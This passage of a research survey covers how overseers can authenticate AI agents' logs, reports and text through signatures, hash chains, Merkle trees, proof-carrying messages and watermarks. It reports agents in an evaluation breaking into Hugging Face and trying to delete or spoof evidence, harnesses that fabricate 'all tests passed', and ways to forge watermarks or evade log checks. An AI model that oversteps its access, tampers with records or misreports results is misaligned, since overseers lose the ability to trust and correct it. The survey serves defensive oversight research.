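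The forger would then have to fit an ellipse to the samples, which takes time proportional to d<sup>6</sup> with known methods. The team recovered the ellipse of a model with one million parameters and timed the calculation for values of d up to 256. Extrapolating from these timings, they estimate that the calculation for the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 16,000 years on their computer, though they say to take this figure "with a grain of salt". They have not proved that no faster method exists. Even if none does, the difficulty grows only as a power of d, which is far short of the usual standard in cryptography.

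For this check, the overseer needs the probabilities of at least d tokens, which means thousands for a large model. The text of a report is not enough, because it shows only the token the model chose at each step. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to such probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds.

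The overseer also needs the ellipse, but not the prompt or the rest of the weights. Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipse to the shared key of a MAC. As with a MAC, a regulator could not tell whether a set of probabilities came from the provider or the overseer. The researchers suggest the law could require providers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party, which could settle a dispute if a provider denied producing a harmful output.

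A genuine set of probabilities shows only which model produced a single token. An attacker could collect genuine sets from many conversations and arrange them so that the most likely tokens spell "test run 17 passed". Each set would pass the check, although the model never wrote the sentence. The provider could let the overseer search a database of everything the model has produced, but this might be too expensive to maintain. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest using the probabilities themselves, which contain a lot of information about the text before them. Software could try to reconstruct that text and flag a report whose parts do not fit together.

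## Tests of tamper-evident logs of AI agents

An overseer who investigates a failure usually works from a log, which may hold thousands of entries and have sat on the provider's computers for months. A signature on each entry lets the overseer detect alterations but not deletions. Agents may also tamper with their own logs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brömme recounts in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) that the outside investigators found attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in the agents' transcripts. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such changes but does not prevent them.

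### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, define the link for entry e<sub>j</sub> as

ℓ<sub>j</sub> = H(e<sub>j</sub> ‖ ℓ<sub>j−1</sub>),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. A server signs a starting record, whose hash is ℓ<sub>0</sub>, and signs the final link when the session ends. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, so changing an entry changes its link and every later one.

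Suppose a log has three entries and somebody changes "failed" to "passed" in the second. With invented four-character hashes, the links are:

| Entry | Original link | Link recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Test run 15 passed" | 8c41 | 8c41 |
| 2. "Test run 16 failed", changed to "passed" | 27be | d903 |
| 3. "Test run 17 failed, I stopped" | f05a | 61c7 |

If the editor leaves the stored links alone, the check fails at entry 2 because the new text no longer produces 27be. If the editor also replaces the later links, the chain is consistent again but ends in 61c7, while the signature covers f05a. The editor would need the signing key to sign the new final link. A provider that holds this key can therefore rewrite its own log undetected, unless someone outside the company has kept the old final link.

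In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain without a signed final link by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain exposed every reordering, but not edits or deletions of the last event, since no later link depended on it. It also never exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log, each a valid chain, and shows them to different people.

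### Checking a log without reading it

To check one entry in a chain, an overseer has to work through all the later ones. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes this faster. For four entries with hashes h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>4</sub>, the hash at the top, called the root, is

R = H(H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ h<sub>2</sub>) ‖ H(h<sub>3</sub> ‖ h<sub>4</sub>)).

The operator signs the root R and the number of entries, which together form a checkpoint. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the overseer the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of h<sub>4</sub> and H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ h<sub>2</sub>). The overseer hashes the entry, combines the result with these two hashes and compares the final hash with R. An inclusion proof for a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes.

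A dishonest operator could still sign different checkpoints for different overseers. *PCM* describes one remedy, an independent witness that countersigns a checkpoint only if it is consistent with all the earlier ones the witness has seen. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They build a tree for every 100 events and combine its root M<sub>t</sub> with the previous published value:

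R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>).

With published roots, their system exposed forks at all ten positions.

In the Agent Flight Recorder, the public ledger holds only hashes, so the log's contents can stay private. An overseer can confirm that a record is in the published log without reading the event it describes. The operator can later hand over the decryption key for that one event, and the overseer can then check the text against the hash in the record.

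A plain hash does not hide a short, predictable entry, because anyone can hash "test run 17 passed" and "test run 17 failed" and see which one matches. *PCM* therefore hashes a tool's inputs with a secret random number, which the sender reveals only for the entries it opens.

A provider could also publish its whole log, which would then be authentic without being secret, like a signed report on a public channel.

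Recording an event in a tamper-evident log takes little time or storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, it took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Using measurements on a test network and assumed fees, they estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The timings come mostly from simulated agents, although the team also replayed 38 events from real ones.

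An attacker who takes over the recording machine can still rewrite events whose root the operator has not yet published. At one event per second, that is up to 100 seconds of history. Publishing after every ten events would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost to $22.95. Nobody can rely on entries the machine writes after the takeover.

### A log can be intact but incomplete

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that these checks cannot show that a log contains everything the agent did. In an invented example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and lists three emails. But the firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing mail must pass through, lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or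 a person may have used the account. The auditor cannot tell from the valid signatures which of these happened.

Zhao's general argument compares two possible histories. Suppose the firm claims that a person approved every external email. In one history, the agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it sends the same two and a third that nobody approved, and it leaves the third out of its log. The logs and their signatures, links and checkpoints are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

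The proof assumes that the firm may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent records are accurate. Under these assumptions, one confirmed violation contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that someone other than the firm wrote and that would have shown any violation.

Numbering the log entries reveals when somebody deletes a numbered entry, but not when the harness never records an event. A harness that omits the failure of test run 17 can give the next entry the next number, which leaves no gap.

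Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not aim to be complete. They suggest that attesting the program through which an agent calls its tools could make the recorder harder to bypass.

### The test with 28 false logs

Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from September, revised in November, in which a harness falsified its own log. Dai and colleagues modified aider, a program that lets a language model edit code. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of its log. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model had never written, claiming that all the tests had passed. Aider also computed a hash chain over its log. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it had to, because aider computed the hashes from whatever it had written.

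Dai and colleagues detected all 28 falsehoods by comparing aider's log with a second log, kept by software outside aider. The outside software recorded every request to the model, every reply, the processes that started and the files that changed. Anything missing from aider's log was an omission, and anything found only in aider's log was a fabrication or an alteration.

They call this their easiest test, because they knew in advance what was false. In the harder tests, they altered copies of logs and checked each one on its own:

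| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifies its own log | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New logs from five harnesses, with a second company's model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions partly added later |
| Three harnesses with a third company's model, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

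The exemptions cover text that a harness has a legitimate reason to record even though the text never passed between the harness and the model. The third test is the best evidence that the comparison works on unfamiliar logs, because Dai and colleagues could not adjust the exemptions to fit the results.

The third test also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left 37 of 412 tool calls out of its logs, across 19 of 28 runs. In most of these cases, the model had sent several tool calls in one reply. SWE-agent accepts only one at a time, so it rejected the reply and asked for another. It recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, so an overseer reading the log would have seen nothing wrong.

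Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. When Dai and colleagues asked a Claude model whether logs had been altered, it flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Neither of the two models tested could tell the aider logs with a missing reply from honest logs.

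Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks, using one language model to judge it and another to check the verdicts. None of the frameworks keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### What the outside log depends on

The method works only if the harness cannot write to the outside log or reach the model by another route. In the original 28 runs, aider had access to credentials that would have let it add entries to the outside log, though it did not use them. Dai and colleagues repeated the test with the harness isolated and got the same result.

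Whoever runs the outside log must also be honest. Dai and colleagues checked this for the 84 runs in the third test by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 calls. The copies matched the outside log byte for byte. If the provider is the party under investigation, its copies are not independent evidence.

A harness can also give the model false information. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues set up a harness to change the output of a failed test to a pass before the model saw it. The false result then appeared in the record of messages to the model. But the outside log also held the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed.

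Fabrications are harder to detect when the attacker knows the checking rules. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules and asked it to add 100 undetectable fabrications over two rounds. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the log passed the original check. A stricter version of the check, repaired after the first round, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

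The study covers five harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, so it does not show how well the comparison works for agents that run for days.

### Non-repudiation for agents

Non-repudiation means that somebody who did something cannot later credibly deny it. Keita and Homan extend the idea to AI agents. Their definition starts with a rule that selects which actions must go into the log, such as tool calls, file changes and messages. For each such action, the log must fix three things:

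- The identity of the agent that acted.
- The content of the action, meaning its inputs and outputs as observed at the time.
- Its position in the session.

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, denies or changes a logged entry, a verifier must reject the log and locate the altered entry. Keita and Homan also require completeness, meaning that an action cannot take effect until its entry is in the log. Telling the agent to log its own actions does not meet this condition, because it could act without logging.

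Keita and Homan's software, K-Veritas, intercepts an agent's tool calls and adds each one to a hash chain before it takes effect. A separate server signs the start and end of the chain, so the operator never holds the signing key. But the server receives only hashes and cannot verify that an entry describes what happened. Keita and Homan also acknowledge that software of this kind cannot detect a compromised operating system that feeds it false information. They derive the properties from the design and do not test the agent log against attacks.

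A signed log entry does not settle every question of responsibility. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organisation sign a record of its own agents' actions, but notes that the signature commits the organisation to the record's accuracy and does not prove that the actions happened. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that a key holder signed something, which signatures reliably provide, from proof that a person understood and intended the result. The latter is an open problem because a person approves a task and the agent then chooses the individual actions.

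### Messages that carry another party's records

*PCM* argues that a secure channel between agents confirms only who sent a claim, but "the sender is the very party whose claims are in doubt". Its protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, sends the claim together with evidence from another party.

Suppose agent B wants to tell agent A that the tests passed. The protocol has four steps:

1. B asks to run the tests. A separate service, the signer, records the request in a Merkle log that B cannot write to.
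2. An executor outside B's control runs the tests and reports the result to the signer, which records that too.
3. B attaches the relevant records to its message, with inclusion proofs and a checkpoint. The signer then signs the whole message.
4. A checks the signature, proofs and records, and marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed.

If B runs the tests itself, the signer records the result as B's own report, and A marks the claim as unproven.

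The rules also have to connect each record to the claim it supports. An agent chooses the names of its own tool calls, so it could name a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve the read, and then cite that approval as permission for a refund. The protocol requires linked records of the approval, the question the person answered, and the action they were asked to approve. Before acting on a refund request, the receiver must also check that the approval covers that request.

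*PCM* tests its protocol on 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file changes and human approvals. Lies appear in 712 of the messages. The receiver accepted ten of these (1.4%), rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. All ten accepted messages relied on genuine but outdated evidence. In five of them, the sender cited a passing test run even though the tests had failed after a later code change.

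The tests contradicted two of the four hypotheses set beforehand. One was that the receiver would accept no lies, but it accepted at least one. The other was that it would confirm at least 99% of honest claims that had suitable evidence, but it confirmed 76 of 78, or 97.4%. In both of the claims it failed to confirm, an agent had reached a website that returned a "not found" error, and the protocol treated this as a failure to reach the site. The other two hypotheses held. The receiver never treated an agent's own report as proof, and two separately written verifiers agreed on every message.

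Plain A2A accepted all 712 lies, and models of six deployed agent protocols accepted between 504 and 712. The comparison used models built from the protocols' specifications rather than their real software, and the study added these models after its first results. The same author designed the protocol and the set of lies, so the 1.4% figure may not hold for other lies.

Typical messages were between 1.9 and 11.7 kilobytes, and verification took about a millisecond. An honest sender had to wait about a second for a checkpoint that covered its latest records.

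The receiver has to trust the signer and the executor. In the current version, one key signs messages, checkpoints and permissions, so anyone who stole it could forge all three. Witnesses would make forged checkpoints detectable, but they do not countersign messages or permissions.

The protocol also cannot prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to attach. A proposed extension would require the sender to include every record between the event it cites and the time of the message. If the sender cited passing tests, for example, the receiver could then see that they had later failed, as long as the signer had recorded the failure.

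### The EU's record-keeping duty

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a recent amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that it does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

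## Proofs and forgery experiments on text watermarks

A signature no longer matches a text once someone rewords it, and people who copy a text into an email usually leave the signature behind. A text watermark can avoid both problems because the evidence is in the words themselves. The model favours certain words according to a secret key, and a detector with the key checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. Researchers developed the method mainly to tell AI text from human writing. An overseer would need more than that, because the watermark would have to prove that a particular provider's model wrote a particular report.

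### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on its scores for the possible tokens. KGW, a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the key and the preceding tokens to choose part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and adds a fixed bonus to the score of every token on it. The list changes from one position to the next, whereas a simpler scheme called Unigram keeps the same list throughout. Other schemes, such as Google's SynthID-Text, leave the scores unchanged and use the key to influence the random draw.

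Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues explain in *TANGO* (2026) that adding a bonus β to a token's score multiplies its probability by e<sup>β</sup>, before the model rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the KGW settings that An, Park and colleagues used in *DITTO* (2025), half the vocabulary is green and each green token gets a bonus of 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely before the rescaling. This raises a 50% chance of choosing a green token to about 95%. But if a token that is not green had a 99.9% probability, the chance of choosing a green one rises only to about 2%. The watermark is therefore weak in predictable text.

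The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It works out which tokens are green and counts them. With half the vocabulary green, a text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones by chance. If it contains C, the score is

z = (C − T/2) / (√T / 2),

which measures the surplus in standard deviations. An and colleagues count a text as watermarked if z is above 4. With invented counts, the scores might be:

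| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 100 | 52 | 0.4 |
| Written by the watermarked model | 100 | 75 | 5.0 |
| The model's text with one word changed | 100 | 73 at worst | 4.6 |
| A very short report from the model | 8 | 8 | 2.8 |

If the tokens were independent, unwatermarked text would score above 4 about once in 30,000 times. In real text, neighbouring words are related, so the rate can differ. Arabi and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold for each model by scoring unwatermarked text.

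The last row shows that the report "test run 17 failed, I stopped", which is about eight tokens long, would not pass even if every token were green. When all the tokens are green, z equals √T, so a text needs at least 17 tokens to get above 4, and in practice it needs many more.

### Surviving edits and proving origin

People want a watermark to survive editing, so that a student cannot hide the use of AI by changing a few words. They also want it to prove origin, so that nobody can attribute a text to a model that did not write it. The example in the table shows how these goals conflict. Suppose the 100-token report contains the sentence "the patch is not safe to install", and somebody changes "not" to "now". The new word may not be green, and the next word may no longer be green, because its green list depends on the word before it. At worst, the score falls from 5.0 to 4.6, and the detector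 still attributes the altered report to the model.

The detector can't distinguish this change from a corrected typing error, since each affects one word in a hundred. A stricter threshold would reject both, as a digital signature does. This strictness makes a signature strong evidence of origin, but it also means that correcting a typing error invalidates the signature.

In *DualGuard*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a cruder version of the problem, piggyback spoofing, in which somebody adds harmful content to genuine watermarked text. The watermark survives and becomes false evidence against the provider it was supposed to protect. They measured how well KGW's score separates texts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. KGW averaged 0.93 at recognising watermarked text after paraphrasing, but 0.50 at recognising maliciously altered text. Eight other schemes also did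 little better than guessing at the second task.

### A definition of forgery

The usual guarantee against false attribution, called soundness, is that a detector will almost never flag text written by someone who has had no contact with the key. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, point out that this guarantee is narrow. A watermarked reply depends on the key, so anyone who has read one has had contact with it. Soundness therefore gives no protection against a forger who collects and studies replies. It does not even protect an honest person who reads a model's answer and then writes something quite different.

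They replace it with a stronger property, unforgeability. The provider has a secret key sk for marking text, and a verification key vk for checking it. The attacker can request as many watermarked replies as it likes and can have texts checked, within the limits of feasible computation. It then produces a text ζ. The watermark is unforgeable if

Pr[Ver(vk, ζ) = 1 and no passage ζ* of length ℓ in ζ is close to any reply y the attacker received] ≤ negl(λ).

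Ver(vk, ζ) = 1 means that the detector accepts ζ. The parameter λ sets the strength of the keys, and negl(λ) is a probability that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as λ grows. The designer can choose any definition of "close" that a computer can check efficiently. Lin and colleagues mainly use Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of bits differ, and count a block of text as close if only a small share of its bits have changed.

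*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) defines forgery more strictly, as any accepted text that the model did not produce. The report with "now" in it is a forgery under that definition but not under Lin and colleagues' definition, since the rest of the text is close to a genuine reply. Lin and colleagues chose the looser definition because the strict one would rule out a watermark that survives editing.

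The looser definition allows another kind of deception, because only one passage of length ℓ has to be close to a genuine reply and the text around it can be anything. An attacker could put a genuine description of the test method in front of an invented result, and accepting the whole document would still be correct under the definition.

### Checking a detector against a complete record

Two months earlier, Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, had proposed a standard for judging such schemes. They imagine a ledger that records every prompt and every reply. An explicit rule R looks at the ledger and decides whether a given text belongs to the provider. A watermark is faithful to the rule if no attacker with limited computing power can, except with negligible probability, find a text ζ for which

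Ver(ζ) ≠ R(ζ).

A false positive is a text that the detector accepts but the rule rejects, and a false negative is the reverse. The same rule therefore defines both kinds of error, and anyone can read it to learn what a positive result means.

A provider could keep such a ledger and search it, but Song and Shahabi give reasons why it may not want to: stored conversations can leak, some customers pay for a service that stores nothing, and a public ledger would need constant updating. A watermark uses a fixed key instead of a ledger.

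Neither unforgeability nor a signature on every output stops somebody from telling the model to copy out a sentence. Song and Shahabi would require that a text somebody fixed in advance almost never count as the provider's, even if an attacker gets the model to repeat it. This protects a provider from being credited with a page of somebody else's novel. But under such a rule, "test run 17 failed, I stopped" would not be attributed to anyone either, because the sentence is so easy to write down beforehand. An overseer who needs to authenticate short, routine messages would have to use a signature.

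The December paper shows that existing codes meet the standard for an artificial language model in which every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it does not construct a watermark from signatures. Lin and colleagues explain that with real language models, embedding such a code in text introduces errors that break the guarantee. Song and Shahabi sketch what unforgeability would mean when the attacker can examine the detector, and conjecture that cryptographers could achieve it. The February paper, which Song and Shahabi wrote with Lin, contains a construction.

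### A signature hidden in the next block

Earlier researchers had hidden ordinary digital signatures in a model's text. The provider signs one block of text, and the model words the next block so that it encodes the signature. This prevents forgery, but the watermark does not survive editing, because changing a single bit of the signed block invalidates the signature.

Lin and colleagues replace the ordinary signature with a robust one, which remains valid as long as the text stays close to what the provider signed. It relies on a property-preserving hash, a short fingerprint h with an unusual feature. From h(y) and h(ζ) alone, anyone can tell whether y and ζ are close. The scheme then works as follows:

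1. The model writes a block y<sub>1</sub> in the ordinary way.
2. The provider computes h(y<sub>1</sub>) and signs it with an ordinary signature τ<sub>1</sub>. The robust signature is the pair (h(y<sub>1</sub>), τ<sub>1</sub>).
3. The model writes the next block, y<sub>2</sub>, in a way that hides this pair.
4. The provider signs y<sub>2</sub>, the model hides the result in y<sub>3</sub>, and so on to the end.

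To check a text, the detector extracts a fingerprint and its signature from each block after the first. It verifies the signature, then uses the fingerprint to test whether the preceding block is close to the one the provider signed.

The argument that nobody can forge a robust signature has two cases. Suppose an attacker produces a text and a signature that pass verification, although the text is far from any text the provider signed with that signature. If the signature is new, the attacker has forged an ordinary signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. If the attacker copied the signature from a genuine reply, two very different texts have fingerprints that wrongly match as close, which would break the hash. An efficient attacker can do either only with negligible probability.

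By the theorem, if a text of r blocks passes, each of its first r − 1 blocks must be close to the corresponding block in an unbroken stretch of a single genuine reply. The last block has to contain a readable signature for the one before it, but its wording need not be close to the original. The theorem therefore protects only half of a two-block text, but nine tenths of a ten-block text. An overseer should be cautious about a conclusion in the final block of a report.

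The scheme also tolerates only substitutions. If someone inserts or deletes a word, everything after it shifts and the blocks no longer line up. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out many of the ways people remove watermarks. They think a version that also tolerates insertions and deletions is achievable.

### Recovering the original wording

A detector that outputs only yes or no would still accept the report with "now" in it, but Lin and colleagues found a way to recover the original. Some property-preserving hashes reveal exactly which bits of a block have changed, so the verifier can reverse the changes and output the text that the provider signed. They prove that every passage recovered this way is a genuine part of a reply, again except with negligible probability. An overseer could compare the two versions, see that "not" had become "now", and decide whether the change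 mattered.

For an overseer, this is a better guarantee than acceptance alone because it applies to the exact words. It has the same gap at the end because the method recovers every block except the last.

### Who can check, and who could forge

KGW uses the same key to produce and detect the mark, so anyone who holds the key can also forge the mark, as with a message authentication code. If the provider keeps the key and answers detection queries, overseers have to trust its answers, and attackers may be able to use them to improve a forgery until it passes.

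Lin and colleagues separate the signing key from the verification key. They give one version in which the verification key is secret and another in which it is public:

| | Secret detection | Public detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check a text | Holders of the verification key, or people who may query the detector | Anyone |
| What the attacker has in the proof | Watermarked replies and the detector's answers | Watermarked replies and the verification key itself |
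| Who could forge | Holders of the signing key | Holders of the signing key |
| Changes it survives | A fixed share of the bits in each block | A share that shrinks as the blocks get longer |
| Assumption behind the hidden message | A problem called learning parity with noise is very hard to solve | A hash function behaves like a perfectly random one |

Public detection would suit an overseer who has to convince a regulator, but it is also the version that tolerates less editing.

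Both versions need a secure hash function and a secure ordinary signature. To survive editing, they also need text with high entropy, meaning the model has many plausible word choices. If the model has too few choices, it cannot hide the signature, and a genuine text may fail the check. The guarantee against forgery does not depend on entropy. Each block must be longer than the signature it hides, and a text needs at least two blocks, so the method would not work for a one-line report.

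### Forgeries learned from a model's replies

The forgery experiments mostly concern KGW and other schemes without such proofs. An and colleagues assumed that the forger could read the target model's replies but not its internal scores, and did not know which watermark it used. They trained small open models on up to 10,000 watermarked replies from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, then used the trained models to produce text with the target's mark. They set the detector to accept about 1% of unmarked text as watermarked.

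On KGW, between 70% and 99% of the forgeries passed, depending on the target and the type of writing. Genuine watermarked text passed only 68% to 82% of the time, so the detector often accepted forgeries at least as readily. These figures are less certain than they look, partly because the paper gives 93% for one test in one place and 76% in another. Text from models with no watermark also passed in 8% to 14% of cases, well above the intended 1%, so some of the forgeries would probably have passed even without imitating the watermark.

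Forgeries of SynthID-Text passed 84% and 89% of the time for the two target models on creative writing and similar tasks, but only 13% and 6% of the time on book reports, about the same as text with no watermark. An and colleagues conclude that the attack can learn any watermark's statistical bias, but the book report results do not support this. Fewer forgeries also passed, 43% to 55%, when the forger's model and the target came from different families.

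Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, assumed a forger with as little access and much less data. It had 100 pairs of texts, each consisting of an unmarked passage and the target model's watermarked paraphrase of it. It had no access to the key, the scheme's design or the detector. A forgery counted as successful only if the detector accepted it and its meaning stayed close to that of the text the forger started with. They tested six schemes with 400 texts of 500 tokens each. For a forger using a model with 4 billion parameters, the success rates were:

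| Scheme | With 100 pairs | Best of three other attacks, with 7,000 to 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| PF | 62.0% | 6.0% |
| KGW | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| EWD | 56.5% | 56.0% |
| Unigram | 54.8% | 28.0% |
| SWEET | 52.3% | 43.3% |
| PMark | 36.3% | 21.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the first row, which is by far the most dramatic. On KGW and EWD, the new attack was hardly more successful than the older ones, although it needed far fewer examples. The result for PF is also fragile. In a further test of the same forger, the success rate was 60.8% with 100 pairs, but 20.8% with 50 and 25.3% with 200. Two smaller models from the same family reached 33.3% and 29.0%. The other rows are steadier and support the more modest conclusion that a forger with little data and no inside knowledge can succeed about half the time against several well-known schemes.

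PF and PMark are designed to be distortion-free, meaning they leave the model's output unchanged on average over all possible keys. But a provider uses a particular key, and Huang and colleagues argue that under a fixed key the replies still differ from ordinary text in a consistent way. If so, a forger may be able to learn something from that difference.

The requirement to preserve meaning explains part of the gap between the two studies. Huang and colleagues also ran An and colleagues' attack, and on EWD 94.3% of its forgeries passed the detector, but only 56.0% both passed and kept their meaning. Forging the watermark on a specific false test result is harder than forging it on any offensive text to blame a provider, because the forger has to keep the result's meaning. That forger also probably has much less than 500 tokens to work with, and neither study tested texts that short.

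### Several keys instead of one

Aremu and colleagues propose a defence that works with existing watermarks. The provider holds several keys and picks one at random for each reply. The detector tries them all and accepts a text only if exactly one matches. A forger who learns from many replies picks up a mixture of the marks, so the forgery tends to match two or more keys and be rejected.

They tested this on KGW variants and Unigram, against forgers who knew the scheme but had neither the keys nor access to the detector. A forgery counted as a success only if the detector accepted it and it was harmful text that the provider's model would refuse to write. With four keys, the success rate of an attack that averages patterns over many replies fell from 64–87% to 15–26%. For an attack that trains a model on the replies, it fell from 74% and 82% to 1% and 6% on the two sets of prompts. The detector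 rejected up to 3% of genuine text. Combining four different schemes reduced the averaging attack's success rate further, to 9% and 13%.

There is also a theoretical limit on the forger's success. If each of r keys matches the forgery independently with the same probability p, the chance that exactly one matches is

rp(1 − p)<sup>r−1</sup> ≤ (1 − 1/r)<sup>r−1</sup>.

The forger does best when p is 1/r. With four keys the limit is 42%, and adding more keys never lowers it below about 37%. The limit does not rise as the forger collects more replies. But it is far above the negligible probability that Lin and colleagues prove for their scheme, and Aremu and colleagues say explicitly that it is not cryptographic unforgeability.

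The limit also assumes that the forger cannot sort the replies by key. When Aremu and colleagues gave the forger labelled examples, it learned to sort new replies with up to 92% accuracy, and 65% of its forgeries succeeded. Without labels, the best result was 62% against Unigram and 45% against a KGW variant. This defence therefore helps a provider with a fixed green list much less if the forger is patient.

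An honest text can also match several keys if somebody assembles it from more than one reply. Aremu and colleagues therefore suggest that a provider treat such a match as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of forgery. Such matches would be common with AI agents, which may call a model many times before they finish a report. The defence also doesn't detect the changed "not", because an edited reply still carries the mark of a single key.

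### Marks that react to malicious edits

In DualGuard, Li and colleagues try to deal with altered text by using two watermarks, which nearly coincide when the content is harmless and differ when it is malicious. If the model itself writes a malicious passage, it uses the second mark there, so if the detector finds little of that mark in a malicious passage, somebody probably added the passage later.

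On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, DualGuard averaged 0.93 at detecting maliciously altered text and 0.87 at distinguishing it from malicious text the model had written. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless texts, it caught between 26% and 78% of the altered texts, depending on the test.

Li and colleagues used another language model to make the alterations and kept only those that a classifier rated as malicious. DualGuard checks for a change in the kind of content, such as abuse in the middle of a news story. "The patch is now safe to install" is as polite as the original, so the results are no evidence that DualGuard would detect this change.

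### Hiding the pattern from word counts

Unigram is easy to forge because it favours the same words everywhere. An attacker can work out the green list by comparing how often each word appears in marked and unmarked text. Arabi and colleagues designed TANGO, a watermark for diffusion language models, to remove this clue. These models fill in the words of a text in no fixed order. TANGO divides the vocabulary into three classes and favours one of them at each position, depending on the class of a nearby word. The mark is then in pairs of words, so each word on its own appears about as often as in unmarked text.

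In tests by Arabi and colleagues, forgeries based on single-word counts always passed the detector for a fixed green list and never passed TANGO's. An attacker who knew the design and counted pairs of words did better against TANGO. At one strength of forgery, 4% passed TANGO's detector, compared with 51% for the fixed list. At twice that strength, 55% passed TANGO's and 98% passed the fixed list's. Arabi and colleagues also prove a property they call first-order unforgeability, which is narrower than its name suggests. The theorem shows only that expected word counts do not reveal the key under idealised conditions, and it does not cover attacks that count pairs.

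This protection makes TANGO's watermark harder to detect after people edit the text. When the researchers deleted 30% of the words from one model's texts, TANGO's detector recognised 68% of the texts, compared with 96% for the fixed list's detector. Deleting a word breaks every pair that spans it. The fixed list's watermark remains detectable because it favours the same words at every position, which also lets the attacker discover the list.

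### Broken schemes and proved schemes

The experiments and the proofs concern different schemes, so they do not contradict each other. KGW, Unigram and SynthID-Text have no proof of unforgeability. Huang and colleagues call PF cryptographic, but its distortion-free property concerns text quality and does not by itself make a scheme hard to forge.

The proofs and experiments address the same threat. The forgers in both *DITTO* and *RLSpoofer* learned from watermarked replies, which is the contact with the key that soundness leaves out and unforgeability allows for. A provider that reports a very low rate of false alarms on human writing has measured soundness, not how often a forger would succeed.

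Lin and colleagues' scheme has had no comparable test. Their paper is theoretical and does not report how long the blocks would have to be for a real model, how fast the model could generate them, or how much ordinary editing the watermark would survive. None of these studies names a provider that has deployed a text watermark with a proof of unforgeability. Aremu and colleagues write that schemes without such proofs are the ones in wide use because they are simple, fast and robust to editing.

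## Assessments of signed metadata combined with watermarks

Because signatures are easily lost and watermarks tolerate changes, some companies use both for images, audio and video. They attach a signed description to each file and hide a watermark in the content. If somebody removes the description, people can use the watermark to find it again.

The usual format for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that Microsoft helped found. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of these methods, lists Google's Pixel 10 phone and recent Nikon, Leica and Canon cameras among the products that support the format.

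### What a C2PA manifest contains

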